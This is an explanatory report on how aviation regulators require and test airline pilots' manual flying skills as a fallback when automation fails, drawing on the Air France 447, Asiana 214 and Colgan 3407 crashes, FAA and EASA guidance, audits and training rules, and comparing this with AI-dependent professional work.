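# Requiring and Testing Human Fallback Skill: Airline Pilots' Manual Flying and AI-Dependent Work

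## How airline pilots came to rely on automation and how their skills are regulated

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising equipment that flies the aircraft. Regulators still require them to be able to fly it themselves, because the equipment sometimes fails or switches itself off, and nobody else can take over from the crew during a flight. Fallback competence is a person's ability to do a task safely when the automation or AI that normally does it fails or is unavailable. For pilots, it depends largely on manual flying, which means controlling the aircraft's pitch (nose up or down), roll, yaw or thrust by hand, with some or all of the automation off.

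People lose skills they don't use, and aviation regulators have worried about this for decades. They have urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand, required simulator training for rare emergencies, and tested pilots at fixed intervals. Doctors, programmers and many others now give parts of their work to AI, and most don't have to show that they can still do those parts alone.

### What the automation does

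Modern airliners use four systems to automate flying. Pilots program the route into one of them, the flight management computer, before departure or load the data electronically, and it calculates the path and speeds between waypoints. In a circular on cockpit automation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2014) distinguishes this planning from carrying out the plan, which the other three systems do.

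The flight director calculates the pitch and roll the aircraft needs to stay on the chosen path. It displays them as bars on the instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude against the horizon, and a pilot who keeps the aircraft symbol on the bars will follow the path. The autopilot follows the same cues without the pilot, using small motors called servos to move the control surfaces. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots of light aircraft, describes the flight director as the brain of this system and the servos as its muscle. The autothrottle (called autothrust on an Airbus) sets engine power, which usually controls speed.

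A pilot can fly by hand and still leave much of the thinking to a computer, because the flight director's bars show how to steer when it is on. Raw data flying means flying manually from the basic instruments, without those computed steering commands. It is harder because the pilot has to read speed, height and heading and work out the correction unaided.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) sorts the usual combinations into four levels.

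| Level | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Programs the flight in advance and monitors it |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | Enters changes of heading, speed and altitude on a control panel |
| Manual | Off | On | Steers by hand with the flight director's help, mainly at takeoff, initial departure and landing |
| Full manual | Off | Off | Steers and sets thrust by hand without the flight director, for instance to recover from a stall |

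Cockpit automation doesn't always follow this ladder. A crew can leave the autopilot on and work the throttles by hand, or the reverse. Each system also has modes, and a mode can do something quite different from what the pilot intends. The FAA warns in its handbook that an autopilot in heading mode ignores the programmed route and will hold the selected heading until the fuel runs out.

Early autopilots required pilots to enter each command directly. Once crews could program a whole flight, the automation could fly from just after takeoff until landing. Airlines wanted this because it cut workload, saved fuel and opened up airports surrounded by difficult terrain. Air traffic procedures then came to depend on it. By the 2016 audit, the FAA had introduced more than 1,550 satellite-navigation procedures that rely on these systems. Airlines also required the autopilot above 29,000 feet, where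 aircraft fly with 1,000 feet of vertical separation instead of the older 2,000. So pilots can't simply switch the autopilot off to practice manual flying during cruise.

Pilots fly the takeoff and the first part of the climb by hand, since FAA rules bar the autopilot below 500 feet unless the aircraft's manual and the FAA permit a lower height. They usually fly the landing by hand as well. In between, they program and monitor the automation, a separate skill that investigators found lacking in the 2009 Colgan Air crash. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular for airlines, puts manual flying at "only a small portion of total flight time".

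Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automated systems 90 percent of the time. They also told the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that no industry-wide analysis supported the figure, so as of 2016 it was an informed guess. The figure is also vague, because "automated systems" could mean the autopilot alone or could include a pilot steering by hand with the autothrottle on. Long-haul crews probably fly by hand much less than the estimate implies, because ten percent of a ten-hour flight is an hour, far longer than a takeoff and a landing take.

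### Who answers for a pilot's skill

In the United States, the FAA certifies airlines and licenses individual pilots. Part 121 of its regulations sets the conditions for large carriers. The airline must train its pilots under an FAA-approved programme, including recurrent training that qualified pilots must complete at set intervals to keep working. An examiner also tests each pilot in a proficiency check, usually in a simulator, and a pilot who fails cannot fly for the airline again until the problem is corrected.

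Airline pilots can test other pilots on the FAA's behalf, as one of those interviewed for the auditors' 2016 report did, while FAA teams assigned to particular airlines oversaw the carriers. The FAA therefore learns about most pilots' flying indirectly, through a programme it has approved and an examiner it has authorised. This is probably unavoidable with so many pilots, but it makes the FAA's knowledge of their flying depend heavily on what the programme contains and what the examiner looks for.

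The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency outside this chain, investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. It can recommend that the FAA or an airline make changes, but it cannot order them to.

Much of what the FAA publishes is guidance, meaning advice such as a safety alert or an advisory circular, which has no more legal force than an NTSB recommendation. Its rules, however, are binding. The FAA has issued both on autopilots. *Flight guidance system*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (where "guidance" means steering), requires manufacturers to give each pilot a quick way to disengage the autopilot, on the control wheel, and another for the autothrust, on the thrust levers. The FAA's 2014 circular on that rule has some ninety pages on how to comply, but the agency describes its contents as "neither mandatory nor regulatory". A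 manufacturer may satisfy the rule in some other way if the FAA accepts it.

The FAA's 2022 circular contains both requirements and advice, which makes them harder to tell apart. It lists manoeuvres that regulations require airlines to include in training, among them hand-flown slow flight and a hand-flown instrument departure and arrival. It also advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals on ordinary flights, at least occasionally. An airline would break a rule by dropping slow flight from its training, but not by failing to give this encouragement. The wording is not a reliable guide to what is binding. The FAA writes that pilots "must have the proficiency to manually fly the aircraft at any time", but states in the same circular that the document lacks the force of law.

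### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Between three and four hours later, it was flying at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, with two copilots at the controls and the captain on his rest break. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings went wrong, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust.

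The aircraft was still flyable. The engines worked normally, and about a minute later the airspeed displays agreed again. But the copilot who took the controls had raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the copilot flying kept trying to pull it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

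The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds the warning stopped, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the readings on which the warning depended. When the copilot finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to trigger it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

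Lack of practice in manual flying explains only part of this accident. The crew never worked out what was happening, and the investigators also pointed to the shock of the event, the design of the stall warning, and flight director bars that may have made the wrong inputs look right. But the copilots needed to recover by hand from a stall at high altitude, and neither had been trained to do so. Their training had met the regulations, which did not require such exercises. The investigators asked the European regulator to make them mandatory and regular.

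### Asiana 214

Four years later, on 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people aboard. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes the sequence of events.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

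At 500 feet the aircraft had slowed to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, and it kept slowing with the engines at idle. At about 200 feet the crew realized they were too low and too slow. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. Its main landing gear and rear fuselage hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

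NTSB investigator Bramble, in an account published by the Flight Safety Foundation, explained that the pilot expected the automation to resume controlling speed after he moved the levers, and to keep the aircraft above a safe minimum speed in any case. The 777 had such a feature, but it did not work in HOLD. Other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their understanding of the autothrottle. Its logic was intricate. The crew had switched off first one flight director and then the other, and if both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots.

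One could read this as a problem of knowledge or design that hardly involved manual flying. Asiana favoured the design explanation. It argued that the autothrottle should have kept the speed up after the pilot put it in HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), a news report on the findings. The NTSB partly agreed. In a *Safety Recommendation* (2014) letter to the FAA, it asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed and for better training on autothrottle modes.

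But the NTSB also thought that the pilot's flying skills were weak, and traced part of the weakness to his employer. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its crews usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB investigator's slides, *Operational Factors*. Outside a simulator, the pilot had never flown a visual approach without the radio beam that marks the correct descent path. The NTSB judged that with more manual flying in his 777 training, he would most likely have recognised that the speed was falling and added power. That judgement is counterfactual, and the NTSB also listed fatigue and poor supervision among the contributing factors, so it is limited evidence on its own. But it is a plausible explanation, because a pilot used to controlling speed by hand is in the habit of checking it.

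Asiana was a foreign carrier, so the Part 121 training rules that bind US airlines did not apply to it, and the NTSB could only write to its chief executive. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the airline for a policy with more manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights.

Two crashes cannot show how often pilots fail at taking over, because crews who lose an autopilot and carry on safely don't get a long public investigation. But the accidents do show that competence has to include noticing when automation is no longer active, as well as flying without it. The Air France copilots knew at once that the automation had disconnected but could not fly without it, while the Asiana pilot did not know that part of the automation was no longer active. A test of hand-flying alone, with the examiner announcing the failure beforehand, would miss much of what went wrong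 in San Francisco.

Even so, airline pilots must be able to take over from the automation, and they are tested repeatedly on whether they can. Someone may nominally be in charge of an AI tool that reads scans or writes software, but that person seldom has to prove to an examiner, on a fixed date, that they can do the job without it. Could work that depends on AI have both the requirement and the test?

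## Encouraging pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights

The mildest step a regulator can take against fading manual flying skills is to ask for more practice, as American and European regulators have done since 2013. They publish advice, each airline decides how much of it to put in its manuals, and captains decide on each flight whether to switch off any automation. The practice costs little because the flight is going ahead anyway, but passengers are on board, so somebody has to judge when it is safe.

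### The evidence behind the first alert

The FAA first encouraged airlines to promote manual flying "when appropriate" in *Manual Flight Operations*, a one-page safety alert dated 4 January 2013. The agency explained that a recent analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors, but it gave no figures.

Part of the concern came from a group that had not yet published its findings, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. PARC and CAST, two joint bodies of officials and industry, had set up the Flight Deck Automation Working Group to study how crews use cockpit automation. Its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) came out that September. The group had reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports from pilots and controllers about their own experiences. It also had summary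 data from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had watched the crew, and it had interviewed eleven airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

Investigators identified a manual handling error as a factor in more than 60 percent of the accidents. This does not establish that pilots were forgetting how to fly, because the category was broad. It included wrong flap and power settings and missed taxiways as well as poor steering. Some of the errors began with a lapse of attention, when crews did not notice that the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected. A share of accidents also cannot show whether pilots make more of these errors than they used to. The group warned against treating its counts as rates for everyday flying.

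Nearly everyone the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in handling skill, but few could offer direct evidence because airlines don't usually collect data on it. The observed flights gave clearer evidence about one manoeuvre, the go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. When an approach was outside the normal limits for a stable descent, crews went around only 3 percent of the time. In 98 percent of those go-arounds, they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Lack of practice is a plausible reason. Pilots also told the group that the manoeuvre is hard because an airliner that is light and at high power soon has to level off.

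The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommended standards as well as guidance, so that pilots would get opportunities to practise manual flying and so that training and checks would address it directly. But it observed that accident rates had fallen so low that it was hard to make a cost-benefit case for further regulation. This probably helps explain why practice on ordinary flights was still only recommended, while an FAA training rule that November made some simulator exercises compulsory.

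### From an alert to a circular

In its 2013 alert, the FAA asked airlines to make sure their policies allowed manual flying, for instance when workload was low and the aircraft was outside the high-altitude airspace where airlines require the autopilot. It also asked them to repeat this message in ground school, flight training and proficiency checks. But it did not specify an amount of practice, set a deadline or ask airlines to report back. Like the FAA's other guidance, the alert was not binding.

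*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), followed in April. It reported that some airlines required full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA asked airlines to set out the conditions for manual flying in their manuals and to agree them with their national authority. Requiring agreement was useful because an official would have to read the policy. Like the American alert, though, the document was not binding, and EASA printed a notice saying so on every page.

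The FAA took much longer over its next steps, which the United States described in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for aviation. The FAA set up a committee on airline training in January 2014, and the committee began to issue recommendations on manual flying and related subjects in 2015. The FAA drew on them for a second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It published a draft circular for comment in February 2022 and issued the final version, *Flightpath Management*, that November, more than nine years after the working group's report. By then airlines had been complying with the binding training rule for over three years, even though guidance is supposed to be quicker to issue than a rule.

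EASA revised its bulletin in June 2025 and became, if anything, more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that the FAA had raised the possibility of extensive manual flying on normal flights, and calls for a careful assessment of the conditions under which commercial pilots may practise. EASA dropped its request that airlines agree those conditions with the national authority. It also decided that the problem did not warrant a safety directive, which would have been binding. Its account of how widely European airlines' policies differ is almost word for word the same as in 2013, so either twelve years of advice had not brought the policies closer together or nobody had checked again.

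### What the FAA wants in an airline's policy

The 2022 circular, which the FAA still lists as active, gives the fullest version of this advice, in firmer wording than before. In 2017 the FAA asked airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals periodically, but only "when conditions permit" and "if/when practicable and permissible". In 2022 the FAA removed both phrases. It also asked airlines to encourage practice with different combinations of automation, rather than only allow it as before.

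| Flight director | Autopilot | Autothrottle | What the pilot practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | On | Steering by hand to the computed cues |
| On | Off | Off | Steering to the cues and setting thrust |
| Off | Off | On | Working out the path from basic instruments and steering along it |
| Off | Off | Off | Working out the path, steering and setting thrust |
| On | On | Off | Setting thrust while the autopilot steers |

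Flying by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on is quite different from flying by hand without them. A pilot could truthfully report flying by hand every week while always following the flight director's bars with the autothrottle on. That pilot would get no practice at controlling speed with the thrust levers, which the Asiana crew failed to do at San Francisco.

The FAA leaves the decision to fly by hand to the captain on each flight. Captains should weigh the weather and terrain, the time of day, the crew's experience and physical and mental state, the traffic, the condition of the aircraft, and the demands of air traffic control or the published procedure. The FAA advises airlines against blanket rules, such as banning manual flying at night or requiring it whenever the day is clear, because they would take this judgement away from the captain.

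This is sensible for any one flight, but it may not add up to much practice over a year. Captains often have a good reason to leave the autopilot on, such as traffic, a tired first officer or a difficult arrival. A captain who does so on every flight is still following the policy, but neither pilot practises flying by hand.

Pilots on long flights have fewer chances to fly by hand, because these flights carry extra pilots who take turns to rest, and they all share one takeoff and one landing. The FAA asks airlines to adopt specific policies that consistently give these pilots time at the controls. It also wants airlines to plan how pilots will regain their skills after an absence, and to check their policies against evidence such as test results, pilot surveys and recorded flight data.

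### The question of quotas

The FAA advises airlines against simplifying all this with a quota for manual flying, such as a minimum of ten hours a month, "unless based on validated scientific evidence". The 2017 alert contained the same advice without the word "validated".

The FAA doesn't explain its objection, but some reasons are fairly obvious. A pilot who hand-flew ten minutes of each flight would need sixty flights to reach ten hours. Most pilots would have to find the time elsewhere, perhaps by holding the aircraft steady during a long climb, which exercises only a few of the skills they might need. A pilot short of hours at the end of the month would have a reason to switch off the autopilot in bad weather. A quota of approaches, some flown without the flight director, would partly help by counting difficult parts of a flight instead of minutes, but it would still put pressure on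 pilots to practise at the wrong moment.

A quota has the advantage that inspectors can check it. They can find out whether an airline's pilots have flown four approaches by hand in a given month, but will struggle to tell whether the airline has "encouraged" them enough.

The exception for validated evidence is also hard to meet. To justify a quota, researchers would need to know how much different pilots fly by hand and how well those pilots perform when the automation fails. The working group had found that airlines rarely collect data on handling skill, and government auditors later found that few airlines in their sample tracked use of the autopilot. The FAA wants evidence before an airline sets a quota, but it has not required anyone to gather it. Without that evidence, the advice against quotas could stand indefinitely, even if quotas would work.

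### What auditors found at nine airlines

The best evidence on whether airlines acted on the advice is from 2016, so it covers the first alert but not the more detailed guidance that came later. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General chose nine of 81 carriers at random. Between March 2014 and November 2015, its auditors interviewed managers at all nine, pilots at eight, and the FAA teams that oversaw the carriers. They also reviewed 19 plans for initial simulator training.

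Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The auditors remarked that this policy appeared to reflect the FAA's recommendation, which suggested practising when workload was low. The airline's similar condition ruled out nearly all practice.

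Only two of the nine airlines analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. None of the simulator programmes stated how long pilots had to spend on manual skills. One airline emphasised hand-flying for first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation even in the simulator.

Proficiency checks did not necessarily make up for this. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of an error during the check. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible. The FAA allowed varying levels of automation in the required manoeuvres, so candidates who wanted to pass had good reason to use as much as possible.

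Because the sample was only nine airlines, the two that discouraged manual flying could represent anywhere from a handful to about half of the 81 carriers. The sample also gave small operators the same weight as United Airlines. The auditors had no measurements from before the alert, so they could not have shown whether it increased manual flying. Their firmest finding was that, three years after issuing the alert, the FAA had not found out whether airlines were giving pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, and had not told its inspectors how to judge whether those opportunities were sufficient.

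### What became of the auditors' recommendations

The auditors recommended that the FAA develop metrics airlines could use to train and test pilots in monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and each other. They also recommended standards to determine whether pilots get enough training opportunities to maintain their manual flying skills.

The FAA only partly accepted the recommendation on monitoring. It promised guidance on pilots' monitoring duties by the end of January 2017 but would not base training on metrics. It fully accepted the recommendation on manual flying but said its 2013 training rule already addressed it. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the rule's extra exercises would be enough. They left both recommendations "open and unresolved".

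Calvin Scovel, then the Inspector General, sounded more satisfied three years later, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken steps to emphasise manual flying and monitoring, as his office had recommended (Scovel, 2019, *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*). But his auditors had asked for standards and metrics, and an agency can emphasise a skill without defining how much of it is enough. It is unclear whether the office formally closed the two recommendations.

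His office, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, returned to the subject after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022). The FAA had told the auditors that American airlines must have a policy on managing automation, but the auditors found no such requirement. In 2021 they also surveyed 50 national aviation authorities, and 29 replied. Of these, 22 required airlines to have an automation policy, but only 15 encouraged pilots to practise manual flying on ordinary flights. In the European and North Atlantic region, all eleven authorities that replied required a policy, but only four encouraged the practice. An airline can satisfy a requirement to have a policy by telling pilots to leave the autopilot on, so such a requirement does little for manual flying unless the regulator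 also cares what the policy contains.

The auditors recommended that the FAA publish guidance on automation policies and then confirm that airlines' policies, procedures and training were consistent with it. The FAA agreed, and issued the circular four months later. The second part of the recommendation was more ambitious, because the FAA would have had to compare each airline's practice with advice that the airline did not have to follow. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General now lists only two of the audit's recommendations as open on its status page, both about aircraft manuals. It seems to have accepted the FAA's work on automation policies, but it does not explain how the FAA checked the airlines' policies or what the FAA found.

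### Practice that nobody counts

Encouragement can still help. If pilots avoid manual flying because their airline discourages it, a statement from the regulator gives managers a reason to change the policy and pilots some justification for switching the autopilot off. One operator told the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group that it was already revising its policy to encourage more hand-flying and paying for an extra simulator session for every pilot. Advice also suits an industry in which a short-haul pilot may land several times a day and a long-haul pilot a few times a month.

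Voluntary practice appeals most to pilots who are already comfortable flying by hand. The working group found that some pilots lacked confidence in their skills and preferred to let the automation handle a situation. Those pilots need the practice most, but they are probably the least likely to volunteer for it on a busy evening with a colleague watching. Asking pilots how much they practise won't reliably identify the ones who need it. In an experiment that the 2016 auditors cited, most pilots reported regular hand-flying, but the pilots as a group still scored below the FAA's standard.

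Airlines could find out who is practising, because the two that analysed autopilot use evidently got the data. But EASA wants airlines to use such data to monitor how far manual flying causes deviations from their average precision, and to adjust their policies to balance the benefits and drawbacks of manual flying. The drawbacks will show up in the data within weeks, because people steer less precisely than autopilots do, but the benefit may not show up until an autopilot fails, which could take years. An airline that followed this advice conscientiously might therefore conclude that its pilots should fly by hand less.

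Counting the approaches each pilot flies by hand, and recording which systems were off, would correct some of this imbalance. The count would show who was getting no practice, and over time it could provide the evidence the FAA wants before anyone sets a quota. It would not show whether a pilot could recover from a stall at night with false speed readings, as the Air France copilots had to. Airlines cannot let pilots practice that with passengers aboard, so pilots have to do it in a simulator, and a regulator that wants every pilot to do it has to make it compulsory.

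## Requiring simulator training and repeated tests

This kind of simulator practice became compulsory in the United States in March 2019, under a rule that Congress ordered the FAA to write in response to a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York. Every pilot at a large American airline must now practise recovering by hand from stalls and other emergencies in a simulator at fixed intervals, but examiners don't test most of these exercises.

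### The Colgan Air crash

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop from Newark, was approaching Buffalo too fast. The crew slowed it abruptly, and it lost 50 knots in 21 seconds, according to the FAA's *Colgan Air Flight 3407, N200WQ*. Neither pilot noticed how close the speed was getting to the stall warning.

The stall warning came early because the crew had set a switch for icing conditions, which raises the speed at which the warning starts, but the first officer had worked out an approach speed for ice-free conditions. The control column began to shake at 131 knots, 20 knots above the aircraft's stalling speed, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The captain pulled the nose up, and the wing stalled. A device called a stick pusher then forced the nose down to end the stall. The captain pulled against it, and kept pulling when it activated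 a second and a third time. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the first warning, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

Ice had little effect on the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010). The NTSB thought the captain's response to the warning "should have been automatic", but that his actions were consistent with "startle and confusion".

The captain's training had not helped him much. Airline pilots at the time practised only the approach to a stall. According to the FAA, they slowed down until the first warning, then added full power and tried to hold their altitude, and most examiners expected them to lose no more than 100 feet. That standard discouraged pilots from lowering the nose, the action that ends a stall. The FAA had no published procedure for recovering an airliner from a full stall and did not require pilots to experience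 the stick pusher. The NTSB concluded that such training "did not fully prepare the flight crew for an unexpected stall". But it found that the captain's actions were inconsistent with even the training he had received, so better training might not have prevented the crash.

The captain had failed three flight tests before he joined Colgan, and the airline's records showed three more training failures, one of them during a check. Each time he retrained and passed. He reportedly relied heavily on the autopilot in the Q400, which he had flown for only 109 hours. The NTSB believed he had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, so the accident that led to the rule is a poor example of skill decay. It raises more concern about testing, because a weak pilot was able to keep passing.

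### Ten years from crash to duty

The FAA was already rewriting its airline training rules when the aircraft crashed, according to its final rule (FAA, 2013). The NTSB had been asking for mandatory upset training since 1996. An upset is an unintended flight state, such as an extreme pitch or bank angle or an unsafe speed, that can lead to loss of control.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | The FAA proposes an overhaul of its airline training rules |
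| February 2009 | Colgan Air 3407 crashes |
| August 2010 | Congress orders a rule on stalls and upsets |
| May 2011 | The FAA publishes a revised proposal |
| November 2013 | The FAA issues the final rule |
| March 2016 | The FAA issues new standards for simulators |
| 12 March 2019 | Airlines must comply |
| 31 March 2020 | Pilots already in service must have done the training |

Section 208 of the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010 required the FAA to make airlines train every pilot to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls and upsets. It also required the FAA to mandate extra training for pilots who performed badly. In *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015), a circular on how to carry out the training, the FAA told airlines that it had no authority to exempt any of them from it.

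The FAA received about 130 comments on its revised proposal, and airlines called it overly prescriptive. The agency adopted mainly the parts about rare but dangerous events, because it thought finishing the whole overhaul would take too long. It gave airlines five years to comply with most of the adopted requirements.

The NTSB doubted that advice could have achieved this sooner. In its Colgan findings, it judged the FAA's safety alerts ineffective because nobody had to check or record what an airline did in response. For example, a 2006 alert recommended that airlines identify pilots with persistent weaknesses and give them remedial training. When FAA inspectors began visiting 85 airlines in June 2009, some still had no programme for this. By January 2010, after the inspections, all had at least part of one. In 2016, government auditors found much the same problem with the FAA's alert on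 manual flying.

Another 2006 alert, on recovering from a bounced landing, apparently worked better. Two trade associations polled their members in 2009 and told the FAA that all of them had followed it. The industry was reporting on itself, but the result suggests that airlines will sometimes follow advice if it is specific and cheap. The alert asked them to add a technique to their manuals and ground training, whereas the 2013 rule required them to give every pilot time in a simulator.

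### What section 121.423 requires

The core of the rule is section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations. The text in force in July 2026 appears under the heading *Pilots* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. The FAA calls the exercises extended envelope training, because some of them take a simulated aircraft beyond the conditions for which engineers have thorough flight data. Pilots must practise five manoeuvres for each type of aircraft they fly:

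- flying by hand at low speed, close to the stall warning but without setting it off
- flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable
- flying an instrument departure and arrival by hand
- recovering from an upset
- recovering from a bounced landing

An instructor must also guide each pilot through recovery from a full stall and, if the aircraft has a stick pusher, through its activation. Pilots repeat all of this training every 24 months, except the bounced landing, which they repeat every 36 months.

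Under the FAA's circular, an aircraft is in an upset when its nose is more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, when its bank exceeds 45 degrees, or when its speed is wrong for the conditions even though the angles are normal. The FAA wants instructors to concentrate on the moments before an aircraft reaches those limits, because a pilot's chance of recovering falls as the aircraft gets further from its intended path.

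Ordinary hand-flying is on the list because the FAA warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly. Its older rules included a departure and an arrival in both training and checks, but pilots could fly them on autopilot.

The exercises closely match the Air France accident, which involved false speed readings and a stall the crew did not recover from. They match Asiana 214 less well, because section 121.423 requires an instrument arrival rather than a visual one and does not mention the autothrottle or the flight director. An airline could apparently satisfy the wording with both switched on, so the rule does not guarantee any raw data flying beyond what the false airspeed exercise involves.

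The FAA estimated that the required exercises would add 30 to 45 minutes of simulator time to recurrent training and 90 to 135 minutes to a new pilot's initial training. An experienced pilot at an airline that does only what the rule requires may therefore get less than an hour of these exercises every two years.

### Why the FAA had to requalify simulators

Airlines must use a full flight simulator of at least Level C, the second-highest grade. Simulators at Levels C and D can tilt and shift in all directions (six degrees of freedom), while Levels A and B have only three. The FAA considered the extra motion essential because pilots judge the aircraft's response partly by feel. In 2013, more than 95 percent of the simulators it had evaluated for airline aircraft already met the standard.

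An airline that can't get enough time in a simulator may ask to train its pilots another way. It must document the shortage, and the FAA can grant permission for up to 12 months at a time. The FAA intended this for a few old aircraft, such as the Convair 580, that had no suitable simulator. *Enhanced Pilot Training and Qualification*, a notice the FAA sent to airlines in November 2017, warned that the agency would not accept poor planning as a reason.

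But a simulator with excellent motion could still behave wrongly in a stall. Engineers model an aircraft's behaviour largely from flight data. Collecting those data in extreme conditions is dangerous, so for those conditions they rely on prediction and expert judgement. The pilots' union ALPA, the training company FlightSafety and the families of the Colgan victims all told the FAA that existing simulators lacked the data for full stalls and upsets. A pilot who practises on a faulty model may learn the wrong response, which trainers call negative training. Investigators had already linked an unrealistic simulator exercise to the 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587.

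The FAA therefore set new simulator standards in a separate rule in March 2016. The FAA's *Air Carrier Training* page lists it alongside the training rule, with the same deadline of 12 March 2019. After that date, an airline could use a simulator for upset recovery, full stalls, bounced landings, gusty crosswinds or the effects of ice only if the FAA had specifically qualified it for that task.

The need for better simulators explains part of the five-year wait, but probably not all of it. The FAA's list of tasks that required simulators with the new qualification does not include slow flight, false airspeed readings, or hand-flown departures and arrivals. Airlines could presumably have begun those on the simulators they had. The FAA encouraged them to start early but set one 2019 deadline for everything, so the requirement to practice the exercises closest to ordinary manual flying was delayed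 along with the training that needed better models of a full stall.

### Checks, courses and recent landings

Extended envelope training belongs to an older cycle of checks and courses, which the eCFR sets out in the sections that follow.

| Requirement | Captains | Other pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency check | Every 12 months | Every 24 months, or a line-oriented simulator course instead |
| Another check or a simulator course | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
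| Line check, on a flight over a typical route | Every 12 months | Not required |
| Three takeoffs and landings | Every 90 days | Every 90 days |

An FAA inspector or an authorised check pilot gives the proficiency check, which covers a standard set of manoeuvres. The examiner may waive some of them for a pilot who is already qualified on the aircraft.

Captains must take the yearly proficiency check. But the rule for other pilots, as worded in the eCFR, could let a first officer stay qualified by completing simulator courses, without taking another check. Airlines may well test first officers more often than the rule requires. Still, the weaker requirement is hard to justify, because first officers also fly the aircraft and may have to take over from the automation, as on Air France 447.

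The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and three landings in every 90 days, in the same type of aircraft. This is in effect a quota, although the FAA advises airlines against quotas for manual flying. Pilots usually take off and land by hand, so they get a little regular practice, but the rule does not require them to switch the automation off. They can also do all six in a simulator, which helps long-haul pilots who rarely get to land.

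A pilot who misses the 90-day requirement must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One takeoff must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. Asking for something harder than ordinary practice makes sense because the pilot has missed that practice. The check pilot can require extra manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

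### Airlines that design their own programme

Airlines can replace much of this cycle with an Advanced Qualification Program, or AQP. The airline analyses the work its pilots do, designs its own training and tests, and shows the FAA that the result is as safe as the rules it replaces. The eCFR's *Advanced Qualification Program* limits an AQP's cycle to 24 months at first, with at least two periods that each include training and an evaluation. The FAA can later extend the cycle to 36 months if the airline shows that the extension is warranted.

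In AQP's First Look assessment, an evaluator watches pilots perform selected tasks before any briefing or practice, partly to see whether their skills have faded since the last session. This is the closest the American rules come to measuring skill decay. A test at the end of a training session shows what pilots can do after a refresher, which they would not get before an emergency on an ordinary flight.

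AQP airlines may also replace scheduled line checks with unannounced ones if the FAA agrees. Each captain must then have at least one every 24 months, and the airline must carry out at least half as many checks each year as it has captains. AQP airlines must also collect performance data so the FAA can judge whether the programme is working.

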